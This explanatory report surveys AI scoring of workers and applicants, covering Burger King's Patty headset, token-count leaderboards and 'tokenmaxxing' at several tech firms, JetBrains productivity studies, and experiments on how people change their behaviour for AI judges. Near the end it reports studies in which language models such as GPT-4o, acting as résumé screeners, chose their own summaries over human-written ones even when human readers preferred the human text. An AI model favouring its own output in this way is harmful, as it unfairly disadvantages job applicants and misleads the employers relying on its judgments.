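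If the two effects combine, openly labelled AI feedback would still beat openly labelled manager feedback by about 7%. A company could get the full 13% only by misleading its staff, and it would probably lose more of their trust if they found out. The result also depends on what the AI gave them. These employees received specific advice, whereas some of the British agents get a lower score with no reason.

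In *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (2021), Luo, Qin and colleagues found that middle-ranked sales agents gained most from an AI coach. The lowest-ranked agents struggled with the amount of feedback, and the highest-ranked were reluctant to take advice from an AI. Agents did better when human managers and the AI coached them together than when either coached them alone.

A newer set of experiments suggests that people care about what an employer does with the analysis. In *Algorithmic Versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) asked some participants to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an AI analysed their calls. Participants felt that AI took away more of their autonomy than a person did, and were more inclined to resist it, when the purpose was to evaluate them. This difference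 disappeared when the purpose was to help them improve. The participants were only imagining the job, though, and an agent who depends on one may doubt that the employer will use the analysis only for training.

Software can also help agents during a call or chat instead of grading them afterwards. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies in text chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Customers became more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often.

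In that company, more pleasant conversations went together with more solved problems, which the researchers knew because they had data on both. A manager with only a sentiment score could not tell this improvement from the kind Bahala produces by getting customers to say "perfect".

### Burger King's friendliness score

Fast-food chains have begun to score conversations too. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes one app that measures how quickly workers walk to and from their cars and another that rates how warmly they greet customers. The most widely discussed example is Patty, a voice assistant that Burger King put into employees' headsets.

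Patty runs on an OpenAI model, and much of what it does is unrelated to scoring. Workers can ask it how to make a burger or tell it to take a sold-out item off the menu, and it warns managers when a drink machine is running low. Patrick Doyle, executive chairman of the parent company, Restaurant Brands International, said that replacing an empty flavour cartridge used to take more than a day and now takes an hour, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year* (2026).

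Patty also analyses drive-through conversations. Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile* reports that Burger King asked customers and franchisees (independent restaurant owners) how to measure friendliness. The company then trained the system to recognise phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". Managers can ask Patty for the friendliness score of a particular restaurant or shift.

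News organisations and Burger King describe the score differently. WBUR's *AI comes to the Burger King drive-thru* (2026) reports that the headsets give workers a friendliness score based on their conversations with customers. Burger King told the Associated Press that the system is "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts" (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). The company says it combines the data by team and does not intend to record conversations or assess individual employees (Fisher, 2026, *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru*).

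Both descriptions could be partly right. A score for a shift is not formally a score for a person, but it can become one when few people are working. If the same employee takes the drive-through orders every Tuesday evening, the Tuesday evening score is mostly theirs. A manager could work this out from the rota alone, and Gizmodo reports that the platform behind Patty also holds employee schedules. Burger King could reduce this risk by hiding scores for shifts with one or two people on headsets.

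The company also describes Patty as a coach. Its chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, said the tool would "help you as an employee become more hospitable", according to NACS's *Burger King Tests AI Agent to Coach Workers*. It is hard to advise someone on their manner without some information about how they speak. Patty might give this advice through the headset without passing it to a manager, but the company's statements do not make this clear.

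Franchisees run more than 95% of Restaurant Brands International's locations, so a restaurant manager who sees a low score usually works for a franchisee, who may use it for discipline whatever Burger King intends. Domino's already gives its delivery drivers a score out of 100 for each trip and reprimands those who fall below 85, according to *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026). Drivers with too many low scores can lose access to the app they need for work.

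Set phrases are a poor measure of friendliness. A bored worker can say all of them in a flat voice, and a friendly one might greet a regular customer by name, remember the usual order and say none of them. Fisher notes that badly tuned software in call centres has sometimes rewarded rigid scripts over natural conversation. Even if Burger King does not want to enforce a script, workers who know the phrases have a reason to follow one.

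Roux said keywords were only one way to work out how to define friendliness. The company also wants to capture the tone of conversations, according to Privacy Guides' *Burger King is Rolling Out AI in Employees’ Headsets* (2026). Tone could help distinguish bored workers from friendly ones, but it is harder to judge than words, especially over engine noise. eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) mentions doubts about whether such systems can fairly interpret context and regional speech.

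David Pullara, who teaches marketing at York University, told the Canadian Press that it is nearly impossible to concentrate on a conversation while a second voice speaks in your ear. He thought Patty would be more useful for training when no customers are waiting. The tool is meant to make service friendlier, but if its prompts distract workers, they could make service slower and less attentive.

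In February 2026 Burger King was testing Patty in about 500 American restaurants. It planned to have the system in all 7,000 or so by the end of the year, and in many of its 380 Canadian restaurants at around the same time. It is unclear how far the rollout has got. Restaurant Brands International's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that executives discussed Burger King's service at length in August but did not mention Patty. In late November Wilkins described Patty as in use but did not say in how many restaurants.

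On the August call, executives reported that sales at established American Burger King restaurants had risen by 8.5% and that the chain had tied for first among burger chains in a national customer satisfaction index. They credited better food, marketing and operations. Neither result is evidence that Patty works, since at last report it was in only about 7% of the chain's American restaurants. A gradual rollout would let Burger King compare customers' own ratings at restaurants with and without Patty, and check whether restaurants with higher friendliness scores also have happier customers.

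## Leaderboards that rank engineers by AI use

Call centres and restaurants use AI to score how their staff speak. Some technology companies have instead scored staff on how much AI they use, measured in tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, each often a short word or part of a longer one. The companies that run the models usually charge by the token.

Many engineers now write software through a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, run tests and edit code over many steps. At each step the agent sends the model much of what came before, so the token count can grow faster than the work. If the first step sends 10,000 tokens and each later step sends 2,000 more than the one before, a 20-step session sends 580,000 tokens in total and a 40-step session sends 1.96 million, more than three times as many. An engineer who keeps one long session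 open can therefore use far more tokens than a colleague who starts a new one for each task.

### Why companies counted tokens

By 2025 some executives were insisting that staff use AI. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called using AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools, as He, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

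Managers could not easily tell what the tools achieved, but they knew what the tools cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) explains that model providers log the tokens in every exchange but do not share the content by default. Few employers record the content themselves, so most see only each engineer's token count.

Some executives also took heavy use as a sign of a good engineer. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). "Keep doing it. No limit," Bosworth told Forbes. His example is weak evidence that the tokens raised productivity, since his best engineer may have been more productive than others anyway.

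### The boards at Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It counted the tokens used by more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In one 30-day period they used more than 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per person. The top user used about 281 billion, about 400 times the average, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Neither Bosworth nor the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the list.

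Estimates of the cost vary widely. At $5 per million tokens, the price used in the Chinese article, the month's tokens would cost about $300 million. In *The Pulse* in April 2026, the newsletter writer Gergely put the list price at $900 million and guessed that Meta, which probably gets a discount, still paid at least $100 million. Meta took the leaderboard down within about two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Gergely suggests that the company may have realised how much waste the leaderboard encouraged.

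Amazon's board, Kirorank, was also unofficial. In May the Financial Times reported that employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their rank. Roytburg reports that Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but that several employees told the newspaper they worried managers looked at it anyway. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon dropped the board that month because of concern about unnecessary computing costs.

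Microsoft had a similar dashboard from January 2026. Gergely reports that some of the company's most senior engineers ranked in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Some vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings reached the top 20.

Salesforce expected its engineers to spend at least $100 a month on one coding tool and $70 on another. A small display on their computers showed their spending beside these minimums and updated every 15 minutes. There was also an upper limit, but engineers could exceed it by pressing a button. They could also look up any colleague's spending.

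### How employees raised their counts

People in the industry call this tokenmaxxing, which means driving up one's own AI use to look good in company statistics, whether or not it helps the work. One Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it. The engineer also had the AI prototype features they never intended to build and used the agent for jobs that would have been quicker by hand. They were fairly new and worried about job security, and they did this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI" rather than to top the leaderboard.

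At Salesforce, engineers asked AI tools to build things unrelated to their jobs. Many also checked what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average. This can keep one engineer above the average, but it raises the average for everyone else. If a whole team aimed to spend 5% more each month than the previous month's average, its spending would rise by about 80% in a year. Amazon's warehouse pickers face the same problem when their colleagues speed up.

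Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues near the top of the board produced throwaway work. Other staff could see this by reading those colleagues' prompts. One engineer said that careless AI-written code appeared to have caused some outages.

All these accounts of inflation come from anonymous interviews, and Agarwal and colleagues call the reports anecdotal. Gergely spoke to a few engineers at Meta and quotes one at Microsoft, and the Salesforce account comes from an engineer there. The Financial Times did not name its sources at Amazon. The accounts agree across four companies, so the practice was probably real, but nobody has measured how much of the 60 trillion tokens was waste.

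Another theory, from a long-serving Meta engineer, was that the board's real purpose was to generate records of engineers working with AI for training Meta's next coding model. The engineer offered no evidence and said nobody had stated this aim openly. There are also reasons to doubt it, since an employee built the board and records of people wasting tokens on purpose would be poor training material.

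Engineers who ranked low may have faced layoffs as well as embarrassment. According to a second-hand account in 虎嗅网, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it considered token use when it chose whom to lay off in May 2026, and that it kept measuring token use while people were on medical or parental leave. If the allegations are true, the measure would have made employees on leave look like employees who refused to use AI.

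### The case for counting

Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's leaderboard sounded unhealthy, but he told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive. Learning to use an agent takes time, and an engineer who is already fast without one may see no reason to start.

Shopify seems to have handled this better than the other companies. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, when the tools were weaker and most engineers were still experimenting. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that he looked into why the heaviest users had spent so much, so anyone who had used tokens for show would have had to explain that to him. He also found it more useful to ask whose tokens were the most expensive than who had used the most, because those engineers were often doing deep work that others could learn from.

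Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to stop people competing for the top spot. It also added a cut-off that blocks an engineer's access if their spending jumps within a day. The engineer can restore access if the jump was deliberate. The cut-off has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's own systems. Thawar was describing his own project, so his account is not independent. Checking on the heaviest users evidently did not stop careless use. In September 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that some workers were sending colleagues "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that others had to sort out, Osmonbekov reports.

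Companies can encourage AI adoption without counting tokens. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting how many engineers use agents on most working days. Engineers can still fake regular use by opening the tool every day, but that costs much less than running it all night to reach the top of a list.

### What token spending measured at JetBrains

JetBrains makes tools for software developers and has about 2,600 employees. Its internal system counts the tokens in every call to a coding agent. Agarwal and colleagues, some of whom work at JetBrains, matched these counts with the commits (saved sets of code changes) of 404 engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026.

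Engineers differ in role, team and habits, and any of these may explain a difference between heavy and light AI users. The researchers therefore also compared each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks, after adjusting for anything that affected everyone in the same week, such as the arrival of a new model.

In a week when an engineer used twice their usual number of tokens, they made about 10% more commits. The relationship has roughly this form:

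*commits ∝ tokens^0.13*

The estimated exponent is 0.13, which means ten times the tokens goes with only about 35% more commits. An exponent of 1 would mean that commits rose in proportion to tokens, and even the top of the 95% confidence interval (0.03 to 0.32) is far below that. The result was similar when engineers were compared with each other, where twice the tokens went with about 8% more commits.

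The researchers also sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a heavy week (90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a light week (10th percentile). Differences between engineers accounted for most of the variation, and the same people tended to be the heaviest users throughout the five weeks.

The link was weak partly because the commit counts were noisy. When the researchers used the number of changed lines to correct for this, the link became stronger but still fell well short of proportional. The commits did not arrive much later than the tokens, since the link was strongest on the same day and disappeared after about four working days. But five weeks is too short to show benefits that take months, such as an engineer gradually learning what to hand over to an agent.

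A separate survey of 412 JetBrains employees helps explain where the other tokens went. Technical staff who assessed a coding agent had used it for something besides coding in 89% of cases, such as data analysis, research or planning. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Respondents most often said they lost time to wrong or poor output. A prototype that prevents a bad decision can use as many tokens as an hour of useless answers, and neither may lead to a commit.

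These results are associations, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. In a busy week, an engineer may both use more tokens and make more commits, which would make tokens look more useful than they are. A hard bug may take millions of tokens and end in one commit, which would have the opposite effect. If the link were entirely causal, forcing an engineer to double their token use would increase their commits by about 10%. Nobody at JetBrains tried this, and an engineer who doubled their use by asking pointless questions would presumably make no more commits than before.

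The study tests whether token use is a valid measure of output even when people aren't gaming it. JetBrains had set no spending target, so its engineers had little reason to inflate their counts, and Goodhart's law can hardly explain the weak link between token use and output. A company that abolishes its leaderboard may therefore stop the gaming and still have a poor measure of output. However, JetBrains is one company, and it builds AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been testing. Commits also don't measure the quality of the code or the work of reviewing it.

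### The precedent of lines of code

Managers once judged programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. Lines were easy to count, but programmers could produce more of them by writing repetitive or unnecessary code. The measure also penalised people who solved a problem in fewer lines. A programmer who improved a program by replacing 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones was credited with negative output.

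Gergely, and Agarwal and colleagues, both compare token counts with lines of code. Lines of code were at least a form of output, even when a program was padded, and program size was related closely enough to effort that managers could use it to estimate costs. Token counts measure input, so an engineer can use a billion tokens and produce nothing.

Token counts also change when the tools do. A new model arrived at JetBrains during the study, and weeks of work with that model used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. An engineer could have risen in a ranking just by switching to the new model before everyone else.

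Dividing tokens by output does not solve the problem. Some analytics companies market the cost per merged code change as a measure of return on investment. At JetBrains, engineers used only about 1.2 times their usual tokens in a week when they made twice their usual commits, so tokens per commit fell by 40%. An engineer therefore looks more efficient in a busy week, even without using the agent better. Someone who writes most code by hand also looks efficient, because the measure includes the hand-written commits but not the hours spent on them.

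### A target for merged code

A company can also set a target for output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer submits for checking, and merging adds those changes to the shared program. The technology chief and his colleagues followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

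The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer a month, while pull requests rose about 70%. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold.

The researchers checked whether the engineers had only appeared to produce more. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is evidence against the easiest trick, splitting one change into several small ones. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising over the following months. Longer hours might explain part of the gain, but extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of it.

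This is good evidence against simple gaming, but weaker evidence that the company got twice as much useful software. AI can write long-winded code, so larger changes may not contain more work. The researchers also stress that their checks do not measure what the added code accomplishes. They cautiously estimate that AI caused a rise of about 46%, rather than a doubling, and other methods gave smaller effects from starting to use AI.

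The target counted merged code but not the work of reviewing it carefully. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict less human review under such a target. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but this figure could miss defects that take a year to surface.

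The study also gives the best support for pushing people to use AI. Developers who had used the tools for three months produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests as before, and after nine months about twice as many. An engineer who tries an agent for a week may see little benefit and give up too early. Part of the rise in pull requests may come from other changes at the company in early 2026, and productive developers may use AI more. Still, the gradual increase could help explain why the five-week JetBrains study found such a weak link.

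### Rewarding results instead

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, propose judging people by how many tasks they complete for each dollar of computing, with an independent check that the work is correct. If *Y* is the number of correct results so far and *C* the cost so far, extra computing improves the score only when

*ΔY / ΔC > Y / C*

where *ΔY* is the number of extra correct results and *ΔC* the extra cost. An engineer should therefore stop once further attempts bring less per dollar than the work has brought on average.

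The researchers tested this in a simulation with no human employees. One AI model played the employee and supervised another that did the work. They told some simulated employees to keep asking for more and others to get a correct result economically. In a set of real software bugs, the economical approach cut tokens per task from about 21,100 to 9,400, with these success rates:

| Difficulty of the bug | Keep asking for more | Work economically |
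|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.2% | 66.7% |
| Medium | 43.9% | 48.9% |
| Hard | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| All | 48.8% | 48.2% |

The overall success rate hardly changed, but success on hard bugs fell by more than a third. Stopping early avoided pointless checking on easy bugs but also cut short useful work on hard ones. A company that adopted this score might save money on routine repairs but leave its worst problems unsolved.

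The formula can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose an engineer has solved 50 tasks for $100, or $2 each, and could solve five more for $20, or $4 each. Solving those five would lower the engineer's score, so an engineer who wanted to keep it up would stop. But if each solved task is worth $50 to the company, stopping would save $20 and lose $250 of value. An engineer who could choose tasks would also score highest by avoiding expensive ones.

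Xu and colleagues add a payment scheme in which employees get a share of the value of correct work and pay a fine for approving defective work. The fine has to equal the damage divided by the chance of getting caught. If a defect costs the company $1,000 and its audits find one in five, the fine would have to be $5,000. Few employers could collect that from an engineer. The simulation also does not show whether paying people this way would make them work economically, because the researchers instructed the models to do so. Every task in the simulation had a test that showed whether the answer was correct, but there is often no such test for the research and planning that JetBrains staff did with their agents.

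### What the companies measure now

In early September 2026, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Meta's new guidelines dropped criteria such as "usage of AI" and the label "AI Native". According to *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙), managers should now look at the quality and speed of an engineer's work and the complexity and scope of the problems the engineer takes on.

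Accounts differ on whether this is a real change. A Meta spokesperson said the company had always judged people by their contributions and had never used labels like "AI Native" in reviews, but some employees disagree. 龙 reports that token use had been among hundreds of figures in Meta's performance system. Bosworth had already warned staff in April that token use was not a measure of impact. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) says that Meta was also encouraging employees to use its own new AI agent around the time of the September memo. But agents already assist in 93% of Meta's code changes, so the company has less need of a leaderboard to get people started.

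Amazon still tracks token use and similar figures, although Terkowitz (2026) called them "deeply flawed" in a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, and said it was best to judge people by long-term outcomes. Those outcomes are slow to appear and hard to measure, and Terkowitz wrote that the flawed figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". The memo includes no numbers to support this. At JetBrains, combining engineers' figures by team did not strengthen the link between tokens and commits, although Amazon may have better measures of output than commits.

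Terkowitz also advised managers to compare AI users at the 90th and 10th percentiles and check whether the heavier users' output was rising accordingly. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. If the average relationship between tokens and commits across engineers held over that whole range, the heavier user would make only about 60% more commits. A manager who expected output to rise in proportion to token use would conclude that almost every heavy user was falling short, including those doing valuable work that never becomes a commit.

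It is unclear whether Microsoft and Salesforce have changed the practices that Gergely described in April. Some companies have instead capped what each person can spend. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so a cap would mostly affect them. About 36% of their spending did not vary with output, compared with just over 50% among lighter users. A cap on heavy users would save the most money, but much of the spending it cut would be tied to finished code.

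## Job applicants and employees who know an AI will judge them

People respond to what they believe a judge rewards, whether or not they are right. The Amazon employees, for example, worried about their token counts despite the company's assurances. The effect of such beliefs is hard to see in an ordinary workplace because a new score often comes with new rules and new pay. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only one thing, such as whether job applicants expect a person or an AI to assess them.

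### How applicants describe themselves to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies randomly assigned participants to expect assessment by either an AI or a person, with otherwise identical instructions. Those who expected an AI emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and feelings. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

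In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college that would assess how they approached a task. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. For analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", the average was 6.00 under AI assessment and 5.59 under human assessment. For intuitive statements, such as "I would go by what felt good to me", the average was 4.20 under AI assessment and 4.82 under human assessment.

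Cohen's *d* divides a gap like this by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For the analytical statements, *d* was 0.44. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the AI group would look more analytical than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time. In a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, *d* was 0.30. The effect was stronger among younger people but did not clearly depend on how much participants knew about AI.

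People can exaggerate in an imaginary application without consequences, so researchers in another study offered 1,789 people a real chance to join an exclusive pool of research participants. The applicants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the positions of the analytical traits, for a total between 10 (all four at the top) and 26 (all four at the bottom). The median total was 18 for applicants who expected a person to judge their ranking and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equal to moving one analytical trait up two places.

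The researchers also advertised for an event planner on the freelance site Upwork, using two postings that differed only in who would assess the applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). They averaged 4.41 when told an AI would assess them and 4.02 when told a human recruiter would. The site did not allow proper random assignment and the result was only just statistically significant, so this study would be weak evidence without the others.

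### Why the belief does not have to be true

Goergen and colleagues think the cause is a common belief that AI gives more weight to analytical qualities than people do. In the college study, participants rated this emphasis at 5.79 out of 7 for the AI assessor and 4.19 for the human one.

To test this explanation, the researchers tried to change the belief. Before ranking their traits, some of the people who expected an algorithm had to write down why it might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Their median total was 21, compared with 19 for others who expected an algorithm and 20 for those who expected a person, so they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human judge. However, people could almost tell from the instruction what to emphasise. A milder version in a separate study is more convincing. It only asked people to consider how their expectations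 about the algorithm might be wrong, without mentioning emotion, and this still removed the effect.

The belief that an AI prefers analytical people can change how applicants present themselves even if it is false, because they make that choice before anyone assesses them, and the fictional college had no assessor. A company could announce an AI assessment, have a person read every application, and still receive more analytical self-descriptions. If it did use an AI, and the AI favored warmth because the job was in nursing, applicants who presented themselves as analytical would hurt their chances. They might never find out, since employers seldom explain rejections, whereas freelancers scored by a hidden method could at least see their score change after a project.

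Laws that require employers to disclose AI assessment may lead more people to adapt their behaviour, but secrecy would not prevent this. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played a recruitment company's assessment games without being told who or what was judging them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adapting their behaviour slightly more. In another experiment, telling applicants that an AI handles the early stages and a person makes the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

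One study examined whether the change in self-presentation could affect who gets a job. Participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some expected to be assessed by a person one time and by an AI the other. With a cut-off of 6 out of 7 for analytical approach, 27% would have been selected only on the description they gave when expecting an AI.

That figure is easy to overinterpret. The researchers chose the cut-off as an illustration, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns, and no employer hired anyone. Some people will cross any cut-off by chance when they answer the same questions twice. An employer who took the ten highest scorers, instead of everyone above 6, might see less change. If every applicant exaggerated by half a point, the ranking would stay the same, so the top ten would change only if some applicants exaggerated more than others.

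In the same study, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42 when describing themselves, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Applicants adjust their answers for human assessors too, but the adjustment for an AI was more than twice as large. People facing an AI also described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks. AAPL's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (2025), a reprint of a business article on the research, reports the researchers' warning that employers could lose some of the human diversity that makes organisations innovative. The researchers have not tested this with actual hires.

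### Effort and quality when an AI grades the work

A self-description is easier to change than a piece of work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. Half learned that a graduate student would grade their captions, and half that ChatGPT would. Both groups were told to write interesting, effortful and accurate captions, and they earned $1 for each one that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. The same share of captions won a bonus under either judge, so participants had no reason to work less for a judge they thought was more lenient.

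Afterwards, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions out of 9, regardless of which judge the writer had expected.

| Average per caption | Expected a person | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

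People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time than people who expected a human grader, and they pasted text, often a sign of outside help, about twice as often. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades than those written for a person, while the graduate students gave them slightly higher ones. Almog and colleagues attribute this disagreement to length. An extra 100 characters raised the students' grade by about 1 point but ChatGPT's by only 0.5. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students preferred those written for a person.

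The researchers conclude that an AI judge brings more output of lower quality. The evidence is clearer for the increase in output than for the drop in quality. Expecting a different judge changed the length of the work, so a comparison at equal length leaves out part of the judge's effect. The students' grades themselves showed no decline. The difference in pasting may also come from only a few people, since about ten who pasted every caption would account for it.

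The experiment supports Goergen and colleagues' finding that the judge's identity alone changes behaviour, and participants may again have guessed wrong about what their judges preferred. Almog and colleagues suggest that people kept captions short for the human graders because they expected these graders to prefer concise writing, yet the human graders rewarded length more than ChatGPT did. Motivation may also matter, as participants said a high score pleased them more when it came from a person (an average of 4.41 out of 5) than when it came from ChatGPT (4.09).

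Employers have a strong reason to accept some loss of quality. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the graduate students cost $6,480 in total and took an average of 54 hours each.

A larger experiment complicates the explanation based on beliefs. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages encouraging donations to a food bank. Among volunteers less concerned about food shortages, those who expected an AI to evaluate their message spent 12% to 14% less time writing it than those who expected a human to, even when they could earn money for a good message. Volunteers who were more concerned spent about the same amount of time for either judge.

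Abel and colleagues truthfully told some volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic, moving and relatable messages. About 56% of these volunteers thought emotional language and anecdotes were the best way to get a good rating, compared with about 34% of those with human evaluators and about 24% of those with an ordinary AI. The low share for the ordinary AI fits the belief Goergen and colleagues describe. But the volunteers who were told about the human criteria worked no harder than others who faced an AI.

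The two findings are compatible if people hold separate beliefs about what a judge rewards and whether it can recognise good work. Goergen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about what the judge rewards and measured which traits they emphasised. Abel and colleagues changed the same belief but measured effort, which may depend more on whether people think the judge can recognise good work. Their volunteers still doubted that the AI could identify the best messages, and this doubt accounted for about a quarter of the drop in writing time among the less concerned volunteers. An employer who publishes an AI's criteria may therefore change what people write about without persuading them to try harder.

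People also adjust their use of AI to suit a human judge. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 Upwork freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. When a human evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task. Unlike the engineers who inflated their token counts, these freelancers held back because they feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. The fear had some basis, because when Almog later had freelancers rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

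### What language models favour in job applications

AI judges do have preferences, though applicants may not guess them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each one from the rest of the résumé. A model then saw its own summary beside the human one and chose the stronger. The researchers define self-preference as

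*bias = share of its own summaries chosen − share of human summaries chosen*

After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models' bias toward their own summaries ranged from 67% to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, which means it chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%. Three models that the researchers compared with human readers tended to choose their own summaries even when the readers thought the human-written ones were better.

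AI screening rewards an applicant for using the same model as the employer. In simulated hiring rounds for 24 occupations, résumés with a summary written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equivalent human-written ones. Applicants seldom know which model an employer uses, so the safest choice is the most popular one. Xu and colleagues warn that this could lock in the style of whichever model dominates the market.

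However, those simulations compare applicants who use the employer's model with applicants who use no AI. The advantage over an applicant who uses a different model is much less certain. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two rivals by 12% and 15.5%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers controlled for quality using human judgments, none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

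*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and assumed that every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for ten jobs with 50 candidates each, and nine of the eleven scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the models also saw the CV, the strongest preference any of them had for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially none. Scores based on CVs alone differed by about 2.25 points between strong and moderate candidates, so qualifications mattered far more than which model wrote the letter.

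A small advantage can still decide between closely matched candidates. In the worst case, the 25 strongest candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the strong candidates lost their place in the top 25 because of the mismatch. About two would have lost their place once the letters were added even if everyone had used the same model. Pagan and colleagues expect poorer applicants to suffer most because they cannot pay for better models. That may overstate the problem, since companies also offer free versions of their online chatbots.

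The two studies suggest different reasons for the bias. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a résumé reduced its bias from 82% to 61%, but the same instruction also told it to focus on quality, which could itself have reduced the bias. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features of style, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, accounted for almost all of the effect of the writer's identity. A model may therefore favour its own letters simply because it writes in a style that it also scores highly.

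Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o vote alongside two very small models with little self-preference, which reduced the bias to 30%. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would still have reduced it to 41%, so an employer would need to check that such a panel can still recognise a good candidate.

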